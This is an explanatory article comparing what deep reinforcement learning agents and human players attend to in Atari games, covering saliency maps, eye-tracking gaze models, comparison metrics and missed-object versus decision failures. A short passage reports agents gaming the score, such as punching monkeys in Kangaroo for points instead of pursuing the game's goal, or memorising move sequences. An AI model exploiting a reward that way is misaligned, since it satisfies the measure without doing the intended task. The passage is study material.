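# Perception failures of deep reinforcement learning agents compared with people: missed objects and unfamiliar game situations

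## How deep reinforcement learning agents and people see a game

A deep reinforcement learning (RL) agent is a neural network that learns by trial and error to choose actions that raise its total reward. Researchers often train these agents on video games, especially Atari 2600 games, and some agents outscore people by a wide margin. They can still miss things that a person notices at once. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Montezuma's Revenge, a game set in a labyrinth. In one frame, the agents attended to a ladder, which was familiar from training, but not to a new enemy on the left, which drew human attention. Here, an agent "attends" to part of the picture if blurring that part changes the agent's output. These agents had never learned to score in the game, and the frame came from an expert's session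 far beyond anything they had reached, so the case is extreme and does not show how common such failures are.

### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the game returns a reward and the next observation. In an Atari game, the observation is the screen and the reward is the change in the score. The agent's policy is its rule for turning what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The return is the total reward from one episode, which is usually one game from start to finish.

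Rewards often come late. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, point out that feedback about an action may arrive only thousands of time steps afterwards. Agents therefore learn to maximise a discounted return, in which a reward counts for less the further off it lies:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. Mnih and colleagues set it to 0.99, and their agent made 15 decisions per second. At that setting, a reward 100 decisions ahead, a little under seven seconds, keeps about 37% of its weight. With γ at 0.9, the same reward keeps less than 0.003%, and even a reward ten decisions ahead, two thirds of a second, keeps only 35%. So γ limits how far ahead an object's effect on reward can be and still shape what the network learns. In the submarine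 game Seaquest, an enemy about to strike matters at either setting, but the oxygen gauge matters mostly at 0.99 because it becomes urgent only later.

Three algorithms recur in the research on perception failures:

- **DQN**, the deep Q-network, learns a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s: the discounted return it can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. During training it moves each estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, and in play it nearly always picks the action with the highest value.
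- **PPO**, Proximal Policy Optimization, adjusts the policy directly. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and limits how far a single update can move the policy.
- **IMPALA** also learns a policy directly, but many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner. It often comes with a more complex network than the other two, as it does in the comparison by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*.

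None of the three specifies for the network what an object is or which objects are dangerous. If the network learns to distinguish an enemy from the background, it does so because the distinction helped it predict or obtain reward.

### What an Atari agent receives

Nearly all of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the standard research interface to Atari 2600 games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes ALE as a test-bed built around an emulator of the console, which produces a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels 60 times a second. The games are tiny by modern standards, with 2 to 4 kilobytes of code, and the console has 128 bytes of working memory.

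The agent usually receives a processed version of that picture. Mnih and colleagues first combine each frame with the one before it, keeping the higher value at every pixel, because the console draws some objects only in every other frame and they would otherwise flicker. They then convert the result to greyscale, shrink it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stack the four most recent pictures into one input. The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the first DQN paper, used an earlier version of this procedure, and *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) still gives its Atari agents stacks of four grey 84 by 84 pictures.

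Frames are stacked so that the network can detect motion. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a single frame does not show the velocity of an object such as a ball. Four frames show it roughly, but they cover only about a quarter of a second, and a network with no other memory has no access to anything shown earlier.

Shrinking the picture to about a fifth of its original pixels can also erase game objects, some of which are only a few pixels across. In the game Venture, the player's own figure is a dot, and ordinary resizing can smooth away small bright objects like it. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) added an extra step for that one game to preserve them. Dropping colour can also hide objects, because two different hues of equal brightness become the same grey. An object can therefore be lost before the picture reaches the network, and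 training on that input cannot recover it.

The reduced picture goes into a convolutional network, which slides small filters across it. Each filter responds to a local pattern, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. The network of Mnih and colleagues has three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 512 units that draws on the whole picture. It has one output per available action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. In DQN these outputs are action values, while PPO and IMPALA output a policy, which gives each action a probability, usually alongside an estimate of how good the situation is.

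Researchers often simplify the reward as well. Because scores differ so much between games, Mnih and colleagues changed every positive reward to +1 and every negative one to −1 during training. They acknowledge that their agent therefore cannot tell a large reward from a small one. A target worth ten points affects what the network learns to detect as much as one worth a thousand.

### How people look at the same screen

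People see only a small part of the screen sharply at any moment, because only the fovea, a small patch at the centre of the retina, gives sharp vision. They make up for this by moving their eyes in quick jumps, called saccades, which Guo and colleagues note can reach 900 degrees per second. A practised player points the fovea at the right spot at the right time. Where the eyes point is called overt attention, and an eye tracker can record it.

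Covert attention means keeping track of something without looking at it. A player may keep an enemy in memory, or follow it from the corner of the eye, while looking elsewhere. Because an object that nobody looked at may still have guided a decision, Guo and colleagues treat a human gaze as sufficient but not necessary evidence that an object matters. Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, trained networks to predict Atari players' next moves from recordings of their play. The predictions became much worse when the researchers blanked out everything more than about six degrees of visual angle from the point of gaze. That fits the idea that players use a good deal of what they are not looking at, though the evidence is indirect, because the wider scene also holds traces of what a player saw moments earlier.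 According to earlier work that Krauss and Yairi cite, people can combine visual information over two to three seconds without much difficulty, around ten times the span of the agent's four frames.

The convolutional network receives every pixel of its input at the same resolution and at the same time, with no fovea to direct at one part of the screen. A person who misses an enemy may have had their eyes and mind elsewhere, but when an agent misses one, the enemy's pixels were usually in the input and had little effect on the output. The word "attention" therefore applies more loosely to agents than to people, and comparisons between them have to allow for that.

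People also bring prior knowledge to a game. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) gives the example of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Newcomers learn it quickly because they already know how a ball bounces off a wall. DQN started without such knowledge. It was given the number of available actions and had to learn what each one did. Prior knowledge also helps people when something new appears on the screen. A person can guess that an unfamiliar moving creature is probably dangerous, whereas a network that has never encountered the creature can rely only on its resemblance to pixels it has seen before.

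### The human-normalised score

To compare agents across games with very different scoring, researchers convert each result into a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A human-normalized score sets random play at 0% and the human reference player at 100%. Pong's final result runs from −21 to 21, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses reference scores of −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a human. An agent that never concedes a point scores 21, or 118%, which is the maximum. The paper's references for Breakout are 1.7 and 30.5, so an agent with 400 points would reach about 1,380%. Breakout leaves more room above its human reference, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that the second agent is ten times as good as the first.

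The best-known claim in the field used this measure. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues reported that DQN played at a level comparable to a professional games tester's across 49 games. The algorithm and settings were the same for every game, but a separate network was trained for each. They counted DQN as comparable if its margin over random play was at least 75% of the tester's, and it reached that threshold in 29 of the 49 games. The tester had about two hours of practice per game, and DQN had the equivalent of 38 days. The claim was a landmark and the paper gave all these details, but people came to read "human-level" as meaning more than reaching this threshold against one tester.

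The human reference is also a soft target. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the human world records on the usual scale and found a median of about 4,400%, against 200% for Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN. Researchers later claimed superhuman performance for an agent that beat the standard human baseline in all 57 games of the usual set, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) disputes the word on the same ground. How much hangs on the choice of reference is plain from figures in *CR-Eyes* (2026) for the game Asterix. A non-expert human scored 620, DQN 6,012, and the players in Atari-HEAD, a collection of expert play with eye tracking, 135,000. DQN is either ten times better than a person or more than twenty times worse. (The experts had an advantage: the game advanced nearly frame by frame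 and gave them time to look and think.)

Even with a better reference, the formula would still use only average scores, which don't show how the agent got its points. For example, the ALE in its basic form is fully deterministic, meaning the same actions always lead to the same states. Toromanoff and colleagues note that an algorithm can therefore score highly by memorising a good sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. The usual safeguard is "sticky actions", where the emulator repeats the previous action with a probability of 0.25 whatever the agent chooses, so a memorised sequence soon goes wrong. Sticky actions force the agent to respond to the screen, but not to any particular part of it.

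An agent can also score points without pursuing the purpose of the game, a problem that *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) discusses. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother trying to reach her joey, but punching monkeys also earns points, so an agent that stands still and punches may get a respectable score. The score also normally comes from the same game the agent trained on, so it gives almost no information about how the agent would play if a colour, a layout or an opponent's behaviour changed.

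### What a failure can mean

A missed-object failure is a mistake an agent makes when its output hardly depends on an object that matters for the decision. For example, an agent playing Pong lets the ball past its paddle, and its output would have been much the same with the ball erased from the picture. If the output did depend on the ball and the paddle still went the wrong way, the mistake is a decision failure. Guo and colleagues make this distinction between "bad perception" and "bad policy", and use human attention as their guide to which objects matter.

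Blüml and colleagues add another possibility, that an agent may rely on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can play well by following that paddle until the opponent behaves differently.

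These descriptions can overlap. If an agent follows the opponent's paddle, its output may also barely depend on the ball, and the shortcut would explain why this didn't hurt its performance in training. The distinction still matters because the problems need different fixes. More practice at steering will do little for a network whose output ignores the ball, nor will a sharper picture of the ball help much if the network has learned to follow something easier.

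Shortcuts cause failures under distribution shift, when the situations an agent meets differ from those it was trained on. The shift can be any change in how often situations occur, including the appearance of ones that never came up in training. Someone may alter the game. For instance, Blüml and colleagues move the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one or three pixels, which people often do not notice. The game may also stay the same while the agent reaches a screen it has never reached before, as with the enemy in Montezuma's Revenge. This second kind of shift is always possible in reinforcement learning, because the policy determines which situations come up, and even a small update to it can change them considerably.

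A shift is a change in the situations an agent faces, and it need not cause a failure. If the opponent in Pong freezes after returning the ball, an agent that follows the ball can keep playing as before, while one that follows the opponent's paddle is likely to fail. The two agents may have scored the same in the original game, which is why Blüml and colleagues object to the common practice of training and testing in the same environment.

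## Measuring what an agent attends to and comparing it with human gaze

To tell a missed-object failure from a decision failure, a researcher needs two maps of the same game frame. One shows which parts of the picture the agent's output depends on, and the other shows where a person would look. Guo and colleagues made both maps for six Atari games (Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Montezuma's Revenge, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest) and based all their conclusions about why agents fail on comparing them.

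### Mapping what the output depends on

A saliency map scores each region of an image by how much the agent's output depends on it. Guo and colleagues took their method from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. It works by spoiling the picture one small patch at a time:

1. Run the frame through the network and record its logits, the raw scores (one per action) that a final step called softmax turns into probabilities.
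2. Blur a small patch around the pixel (i, j), leave the rest of the frame as it was, and run the network again.
3. Take half the squared distance between the two sets of logits.
4. Repeat with the patch centred on every fifth pixel in each direction.
5. Divide each result by the total, so that the whole map sums to 1.

The third step gives the saliency score:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

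Here I is the original frame, Φ(I, i, j) is the frame with the blurred patch, and π_u is the logits. Suppose an agent's logits for left, stay and right are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The differences are 0.8, −0.4 and 0, their squares sum to 0.8, and S is half of that, 0.4. If blurring a patch of background changes each logit by only 0.01, S is 0.00015.

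In this example, "left" still has the highest logit after the ball is blurred. S measures how far the logits move, not whether the agent would have acted differently. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a blur that raised all three equally would make S positive without changing the policy.

The grid in step 4 saves a lot of computing because it needs only 256 blurred frames, instead of 6,400, for the 80 by 80 picture that Greydanus and colleagues used. Step 5 makes maps comparable but discards the overall strength of the reaction, leaving only each region's share of the agent's sensitivity. An enemy can have a small share because the agent ignores it, or because something else on the screen has a much larger effect.

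An older approach, which needs less computation, uses gradients to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. According to Greydanus and colleagues, the pixel changes with the largest effect often have no physical meaning and make the frame unlike any real game picture. Guo and colleagues rejected gradient maps because the maps can highlight irrelevant regions. Covering a patch with a grey square adds the square's own edges and colour to the frame. A blur adds less, and blurring a ball, for example, spreads out its pixels so that the network has less precise information about where the ball is.

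### Recording and predicting human gaze

The human gaze data for this comparison comes from eye tracking. In *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded four people playing 20 Atari games for a total of 117 hours, logging every action and nearly 329 million gaze positions. Many objects in these games are tiny, so the eye tracker had to be accurate. Its average error was 0.4 degrees of visual angle on a screen about 45 degrees wide.

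Zhang and colleagues paused the game at every frame until the player pressed a key. If the player held the key down, the game ran at 20 frames per second instead of the usual 60. They did this partly because people need roughly 250 to 300 milliseconds to respond, so a recording at full speed pairs each action with the wrong frame. In a Breakout example, the player moved to catch the ball 17 frames after the frame that required it.

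The other reason was that people in a hurry overlook things. Zhang and colleagues show a case from Freeway, in which the player steers a chicken across a busy road. The player was looking at a red car, and a pink car hit the chicken about a fifth of a second later, too soon for the player's eyes to move. With time to look around, the four participants, amateurs who knew the games, matched or beat the world record in 8 of the 20. These comparisons therefore measure agents against a person with as much time as they like. An agent that misses an enemy this person would see may be making a mistake that people also make at full speed.

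Gaze recordings cover only the frames that people reached. Agents get into situations that good players avoid, and researchers most want to examine the frames just before an agent loses a life. Guo and colleagues therefore trained networks to predict where a person would look in any frame of a given game. Each network takes four consecutive greyscale frames, in the same format as the agent's input. Three convolutional layers condense them, and three further layers expand the result into a map of the original size, which gives the probability that a person would look at each pixel. For the training data, the researchers blurred each recorded gaze position into a spot with a standard deviation of one visual degree. They tested the networks on complete recording sessions left out of training. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so splitting them between the training and test sets would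 have made the predictions look better than they were.

### Two ways to compare the maps

Call the agent's map P and the human map Q. The first measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

CC(P, Q) = σ(P, Q) / (σ_P σ_Q)

The numerator is the covariance of the two maps across all pixels, and σ_P and σ_Q are their standard deviations. CC is 1 when the maps rise and fall together, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, point out that CC treats false positives and false negatives alike, so attending where people do not look lowers an agent's score as much as failing to attend where they do.

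That is too strict for this purpose, because an agent should not lose marks for attending to an object that people track covertly. Guo and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P, Q) = Σ Q log(ε + Q / (ε + P))

The sum runs over all pixels, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. KL is 0 for identical maps and grows as they diverge. Each term is multiplied by Q, so regions that people look at and the agent ignores add a lot to the sum, while regions that people never look at add nothing, however much the agent attends to them.

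A made-up Breakout frame with just four regions shows how the measures behave (with natural logarithms):

| | Ball | Paddle | Lives counter | Background | CC | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent A | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Agent B | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.26 | 2.29 |

To get CC for agent A, subtract the average of 0.25 from every entry. The human row becomes 0.45, 0.05, −0.25 and −0.25, and agent A's row becomes 0.10, −0.10, 0.15 and −0.15. Multiplying the rows entry by entry and adding up gives 0.04. Dividing by the square root of 0.33 × 0.065, the two sums of squares, gives 0.27. For KL only the ball and paddle count:

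- Agent A: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.35) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.15) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69
- Agent B: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.02) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.58) ≈ 2.49 − 0.20 = 2.29

Agent A divides its attention between ball and paddle in the same proportion as the human, but half of its attention goes elsewhere, mostly to the lives counter. This extra attention explains its low CC, and its KL is fairly low because it attends to everything the human looks at. Agent B hardly depends on the ball. Its CC is negative, and its high KL comes entirely from the ball. If both agents then let the ball past the paddle, A's error might be a decision failure and B's a missed-object failure.

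KL depends on how much surplus attention there is, but not on where it goes. The map has to sum to 1, so any attention on the lives counter reduces the attention on the ball and paddle, which is why agent A does not score 0. If agent A put all of its surplus on the lives counter, CC would drop to 0.18, and if it split the surplus evenly between the counter and the background, CC would rise to 0.49, but KL would be 0.69 in both cases.

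KL is also very sensitive to values near zero. If agent B's 0.02 for the ball moved to the paddle, KL would jump from 2.3 to about 25, so a few frames can dominate an average. Bylinskii and colleagues compared the gaze map of a single person viewing photographs with that of a large group, and the average KL was 6.19. A blank map with the same value everywhere scored 2.09. The single viewer's map was much closer to the group's by CC (0.53 against 0), but it left gaps where other people had looked. A high KL can therefore mean either that an agent's map is in the wrong place or that it is narrow.

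### Checking the comparison

The gaze model limits how human-like the agent's map can be, so Guo and colleagues first tested the model on recorded gaze. Its average CC was 0.562 and its average KL was 1.411, compared with 0 and 6.1 for random predictions. They also report an AUC of 0.968, which is the chance that the model ranks a spot where the player looked above one where they did not. Guessing would give 0.5. These are good results for gaze prediction. Zhang and colleagues attribute the similar accuracy of their own model partly to the games, in which players mostly look at whatever earns reward, making their gaze easier to predict.

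Two studies disagree about which games have the most and least accurate gaze models. Guo and colleagues list Montezuma's Revenge as the least accurate (CC 0.447, KL 1.882) and Ms. Pac-Man as the most accurate. Zhang and colleagues used the same recordings and almost the same network, but found Ms. Pac-Man the worst of all 20 games (CC 0.453, KL 1.858) and Montezuma's Revenge among the best. The numbers match so closely that one of the two tables probably has the labels swapped. Which table is wrong matters because Montezuma's Revenge is the main example Guo and colleagues give of agents that miss objects, and an inaccurate map of human gaze would weaken that example.

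Guo and colleagues next checked whether an agent's map depends on the random seed used in training, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the game's random events. For each game, they trained five PPO agents that differed only in their seed, then made maps from all five for the same 100 frames, sampled from a trained agent's play. The average correlation between two agents' maps was 0.924, and they used the average of the five maps from then on. The high correlation suggests that the maps depend little on the seed, but it doesn't rule out distortion from the blurring, because that would show up in all five maps.

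An agent's map might also resemble a human map simply because both highlight whatever moves or stands out. To test this, Guo and colleagues made two control maps, one showing motion between consecutive frames and the other showing contrasts in colour, brightness and orientation. After training, the agents' maps were more like the human maps than like either control map. Training raised their average CC with the human maps from 0.170 to 0.320, so about half of the final resemblance was there before the agents had learned anything. The final CC is modest, not far above agent A's in the example.

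Guo and colleagues also tracked how similarity and score changed together during training. In the five games where the agents scored at all, the average correlation between score and similarity to the human map was 0.813 by CC and 0.790 by KL (reversed, so that higher means more alike). For the motion map it was 0.404 and 0.251, and for the contrast map it was negative. The average is clearly highest for the human map, but the margin in single games can be slim. In Breakout, score correlated with human similarity at 0.664 and with motion at 0.641, so the result barely distinguishes human-like attention from attention to whatever moves. These correlations also don't show that human-like attention raises the score, because both tend to increase as training goes on.

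### Testing the maps by changing the game

The checks so far depend on blurring to find what an agent uses. Greydanus and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained agents to copy an expert's moves in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that indicated the expert's most likely action. Other agents got the same pixels with random values. Both kinds of agent reached or exceeded the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. Their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, and the maps of agents with useful hints highlighted the hint pixels.

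The method can evidently locate a strong cue in a known place, but explaining what an agent does with a cue is much harder. Greydanus and colleagues also examined a Pong agent that won more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached the agent's paddle, the map showed the paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They took this as evidence that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that reliably beat a predictable opponent. They may well be right, but they did not test this explanation by altering the game.

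In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment.

They then ran their own experiments on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Blurring produces pictures that could never appear in the game, and we may not learn much about how the network plays from its reaction to them. So Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which researchers can set the positions of objects and let the game draw the result. They trained agents with A2C, another algorithm that learns a policy directly, and made maps by blurring, by gradients and by masking whole objects.

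In Breakout, a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the bricks at one side and send the ball through it to bounce along the top. The agent's map was bright at the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. However, the brightness did not simply follow the tunnel when it moved, as a general habit of aiming at tunnels would predict. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the map was dimmer at the tunnel towards the left and brighter towards the right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not restore the original pattern either.

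In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the displayed score to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it and making it count down. The agent earned less, to varying degrees and usually because it died early, so its behaviour did depend on the score, as the map suggested. However, the brightness of the score over time was much the same in every version. With the blurring method, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between −0.10 and −0.02, so the brightness did not indicate which changes would do the most damage.

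The third experiment is the most relevant to missed objects. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between an enemy's distance from the player in Amidar and its brightness on the map, although enemies seemed to get brighter as they approached, as one would expect of an agent that watches for nearby threats. In their detailed results for the blurring method, however, nearer enemies were slightly brighter in ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations fell to between −0.13 and 0.13, with no consistent direction, so distance was apparently not what made an enemy bright.

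These results come from only two games and one training algorithm, but they limit what can be concluded from a saliency map. A map shows how much blurring one patch of a particular frame changes the agent's logits, relative to blurring other patches. It cannot show what the network treats an object in that patch as, or whether the agent uses the object sensibly. In Pong, for example, a map can look right even when the agent steers by the wrong cue.

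Dark areas of a saliency map need even more care to interpret than bright ones. If two parts of the screen carry the same information, blurring either one may change little because the other is still intact. The agent can then seem to ignore an object when it is getting the same information from elsewhere on the screen. To show that an agent missed an enemy, a researcher has to remove or move the enemy in the game and see whether the agent's actions change. Guo and colleagues accept this and recommend their comparison for finding frames where the agent and the human disagree, which can suggest hypotheses for such experiments.

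### What gaze leaves out

The human map is also incomplete, because it contains only overt attention. KL hardly penalises an agent either for attending to something that a person tracks covertly or for ignoring it. For example, if a player follows an enemy from the corner of their eye and the agent ignores it, Q is close to zero there and KL hardly changes.

Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Covert Attention by Analyzing Human and Reinforcement Learning Agent Gameplay*, tried to infer what players attend to from their moves. They trained one network to select parts of a game frame and a second to predict the player's next action from those parts, with features from another, randomly chosen frame filling in the rest. A penalty discouraged the first network from selecting too much, so the selected parts should be roughly what the player needed for the decision. With a strong penalty, predictions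 of human moves were at most 2.2 percentage points less accurate than predictions made without the selection step.

Krauss and Yairi applied this to five games, using the Atari-HEAD players and trained agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, the human map included a nearby ghost that the player had not clearly looked at. In Freeway, the human map covered the cars while the chicken stood still and the road ahead while the chicken walked. The agents' maps covered more objects, including distant ones. The researchers compared both kinds of map with a model of where players had looked over the previous three seconds, on a scale where 1 is no better than chance. Human maps averaged 4.40 and agent maps 3.55, though they differed little in Space Invaders.

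Krauss and Yairi conclude that their method reveals patterns of covert attention. The evidence is thin because there is no direct record of covert attention to check the results against. Recorded gaze is an awkward substitute, since a map that matched it perfectly would show no covert attention. A region can also help predict a player's move even if the player wasn't attending to it. The ghost in Ms. Pac-Man is a plausible case of covert attention, but the player might have been heading that way for another reason.

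## Missed objects and wrong decisions before an agent loses a life

The moments before an agent loses a life are a natural place to look for missed objects. For each game, Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames from just before their PPO agents lost a life and 100 ordinary frames. They compared the agents' saliency map with the predicted human map for each frame. They left out Freeway because the agents played it almost perfectly.

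The two kinds of map never agree closely, even after training, so a poor match just before a lost life means little unless it is compared with the match in ordinary frames. If the match got worse before lost lives, Guo and colleagues inferred that the agents were more often ignoring something important, which suggests missed-object failures. If it improved, the agents' output depended on the right objects, which suggests decision failures.

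| Game | Match with human map before a lost life | Example frame | Suggested failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Worse | Agent attends to the bottom of a ladder, human to the player's figure and an enemy | Missed object |
| Frostbite | Worse | Agent attends to the entrance of an igloo, human to the player's figure as an enemy approaches | Missed object |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Better | Both attend to Ms. Pac-Man, whom a ghost is about to catch | Decision |
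| Seaquest | Better | Both attend to the empty oxygen gauge | Decision |
| Breakout | In neither group | Agent ignores the ball in one frame and attends to it in another | Both kinds |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the match between agent and human attention was significantly worse by both CC and KL. The KL values indicate that the agents more often neglected places where a person would look. Guo and colleagues conclude that this game is harder for the agents to perceive than Ms. Pac-Man.

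The two Breakout frames show the distinction most clearly. In one, the agent's map leaves out the ball. In the other, both maps highlight the ball, but the agent lets it through even though the paddle could still reach it. Agents with the same training made both kinds of error in the same game, so a single label for the game can hide a mixture. The results for the other games are also averages and don't show what share of lost lives came from each kind of failure.

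### What the last frame leaves out

An agent can make a fatal mistake well before it loses the life. In the last frame of the Seaquest example, the oxygen gauge is already empty, so attending to it no longer helps. The submarine had to surface earlier, and this frame doesn't show whether the agent's output depended on the gauge while there was still time to surface. If it didn't, the agent lost the life because it missed an object, even though the comparison suggests a bad decision. Ms. Pac-Man may likewise have had no escape by the time the ghost was next to her. The second Breakout frame is better evidence of a decision failure because the agent could still have saved the ball.

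Danger can also make the maps more alike without any change in what the agent notices. Suppose that in an ordinary frame a person divides their attention equally between Ms. Pac-Man and a distant ghost, while the agent puts 70% on Ms. Pac-Man, 5% on the ghost and 25% elsewhere. KL is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05), or about 0.98. When the ghost catches up, the agent still puts only 5% of its attention on it, but both figures are now in the same small region, which holds all of the person's attention and 75% of the agent's. KL falls to ln(1/0.75), or about 0.29.

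In another experiment, Guo and colleagues found that the match improved for Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest in frames from later in the game than the agents had ever reached. They suggest that this was because the player was often close to losing a life. If danger alone improves the match, then an improvement before a lost life is weak evidence of a bad decision. A better control would compare the frames before a lost life with equally dangerous frames in which the agent survived, but the experiment did not include any.

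This problem doesn't affect the result for Montezuma's Revenge, where the match got worse, but the human map for that game may be unreliable. The gaze model learned from skilled players, who rarely get into the situations in which an agent dies, so its predictions may be less accurate in those frames. That alone would make the match worse. It is also unresolved whether the model was accurate for this game in the first place. The agents never learned to score, so they very probably did miss things, but we can't tell from the drop in similarity how much of their failure came from that.

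### How attention changes in training

If missed objects cause failures, agents should improve as they come to depend on the right ones. To test this, Guo and colleagues ran versions of each network saved during training on the same ordinary frames. On average, similarity to the human maps rose with the score. Similarity to the contrast map tended to fall as the score rose, with average correlations of −0.258 for CC and −0.688 for KL, so as agents improved they generally depended less on things that merely stood out from the background.

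The averages hide periods of training when the agents became less like people. In Ms. Pac-Man, this happened before the agents became more like people. In Freeway, similarity fell slightly at the end of training as the agents began to attend to the chicken's starting point as well as the chicken.

Guo and colleagues attribute the general trend toward human-like attention to reward, which makes objects associated with it more salient to the agent. Montezuma's Revenge is harder to explain this way. The agents never learned to score in that game, yet their saliency maps also became more human-like and began to highlight an enemy at the bottom of the screen, so attention can evidently become more human-like without any gain in performance.

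Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis on frames from human play, using recorded fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) instead of predicted gaze. They also measured recall, the share of looked-at pixels where the agent's attention was above the frame's average. Recall rose with score in Freeway, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, with correlations of 0.88, 0.68 and 0.84. In Frostbite, the correlation with score was −0.46 for recall and 0.34 for KL, and neither was statistically significant. The researchers say that their main conclusions stand, which is fair for most of the games, but these results give little support for the trend in Frostbite.

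A controlled experiment gives better evidence that reward directs attention. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built two versions of Pong that looked alike and had a second ball, but only one version rewarded the agent for hitting it. To measure attention, the researchers traced the network's output back through its layers to the pixels and added up the contributions for each object. Agents attended most to the second ball when hitting it earned a reward, and to the original ball when it didn't. In test trials where an agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the one it attended to more. Agents that had never been rewarded for hitting the second ball still attended to it somewhat and sometimes hit it.

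### Do better agents attend more like people?

The failure frames came only from PPO agents, but Guo and colleagues also checked the link between similarity and score in other algorithms, using three to five pretrained models for each. These algorithms included A2C, DQN, two successors to DQN (C51 and Rainbow), and two methods that improve networks by random variation and selection. The researchers cropped the displayed score out of the maps because networks that estimate values, like DQN, tend to attend to it.

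Across five games, the correlation between a model's score and its CC with the human maps averaged 0.631. It ranged from 0.927 in Ms. Pac-Man to 0.298 in Frostbite, where it was not significant. Each correlation uses 24 models, but those that share an algorithm are probably similar, so there are fewer than 24 independent comparisons. Better algorithms may also differ from worse ones in many ways, and human-like attention may be a by-product of good play.

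Beylier and colleagues found that agents with similar scores can depend on different objects. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout. Early in training, all of the agents shifted attention from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle, before their scores improved noticeably. DQN and its variant QR-DQN later shifted attention back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. QR-DQN still reached about 400 points, as A2C and PPO did.

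Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all of their score at some points in training, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall, which none of the agents relied on much, had no measurable effect. The attention measure therefore predicted which agents would fail, which the score in the ordinary game could not have done. The study didn't use human gaze, so its results support testing what an agent depends on, but not using human attention as the standard.

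### How a long horizon competes with an urgent threat

The discount factor γ also affects which objects an agent attends to. Guo and colleagues compared PPO agents at seven values of γ from 0.1 to 0.9999, with 0.99 as the default. In Breakout, agents with a γ of 0.9 attended mainly to the ball. At 0.9999, they attended to the number of lives left, which affects the outcome only much later. At 0.99, they attended to both.

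In a more dangerous example from Seaquest, an enemy approaches from the left, and the agent with γ at 0.9 attends to it, as a person would. The agents with γ at 0.99 and 0.9999 attend instead to the oxygen gauge at the bottom of the screen, which is less urgent at that moment.

Some arithmetic shows why this could happen. Suppose an enemy will strike in 5 decisions, and the oxygen will run out in 50, with an equal loss of reward in each case. The weight of the nearer loss relative to the later one is γ⁵ / γ⁵⁰:

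- At γ = 0.9, the nearer loss counts about 115 times as much.
- At γ = 0.99, it counts about 1.6 times as much.
- At γ = 0.9999, the two count almost equally.

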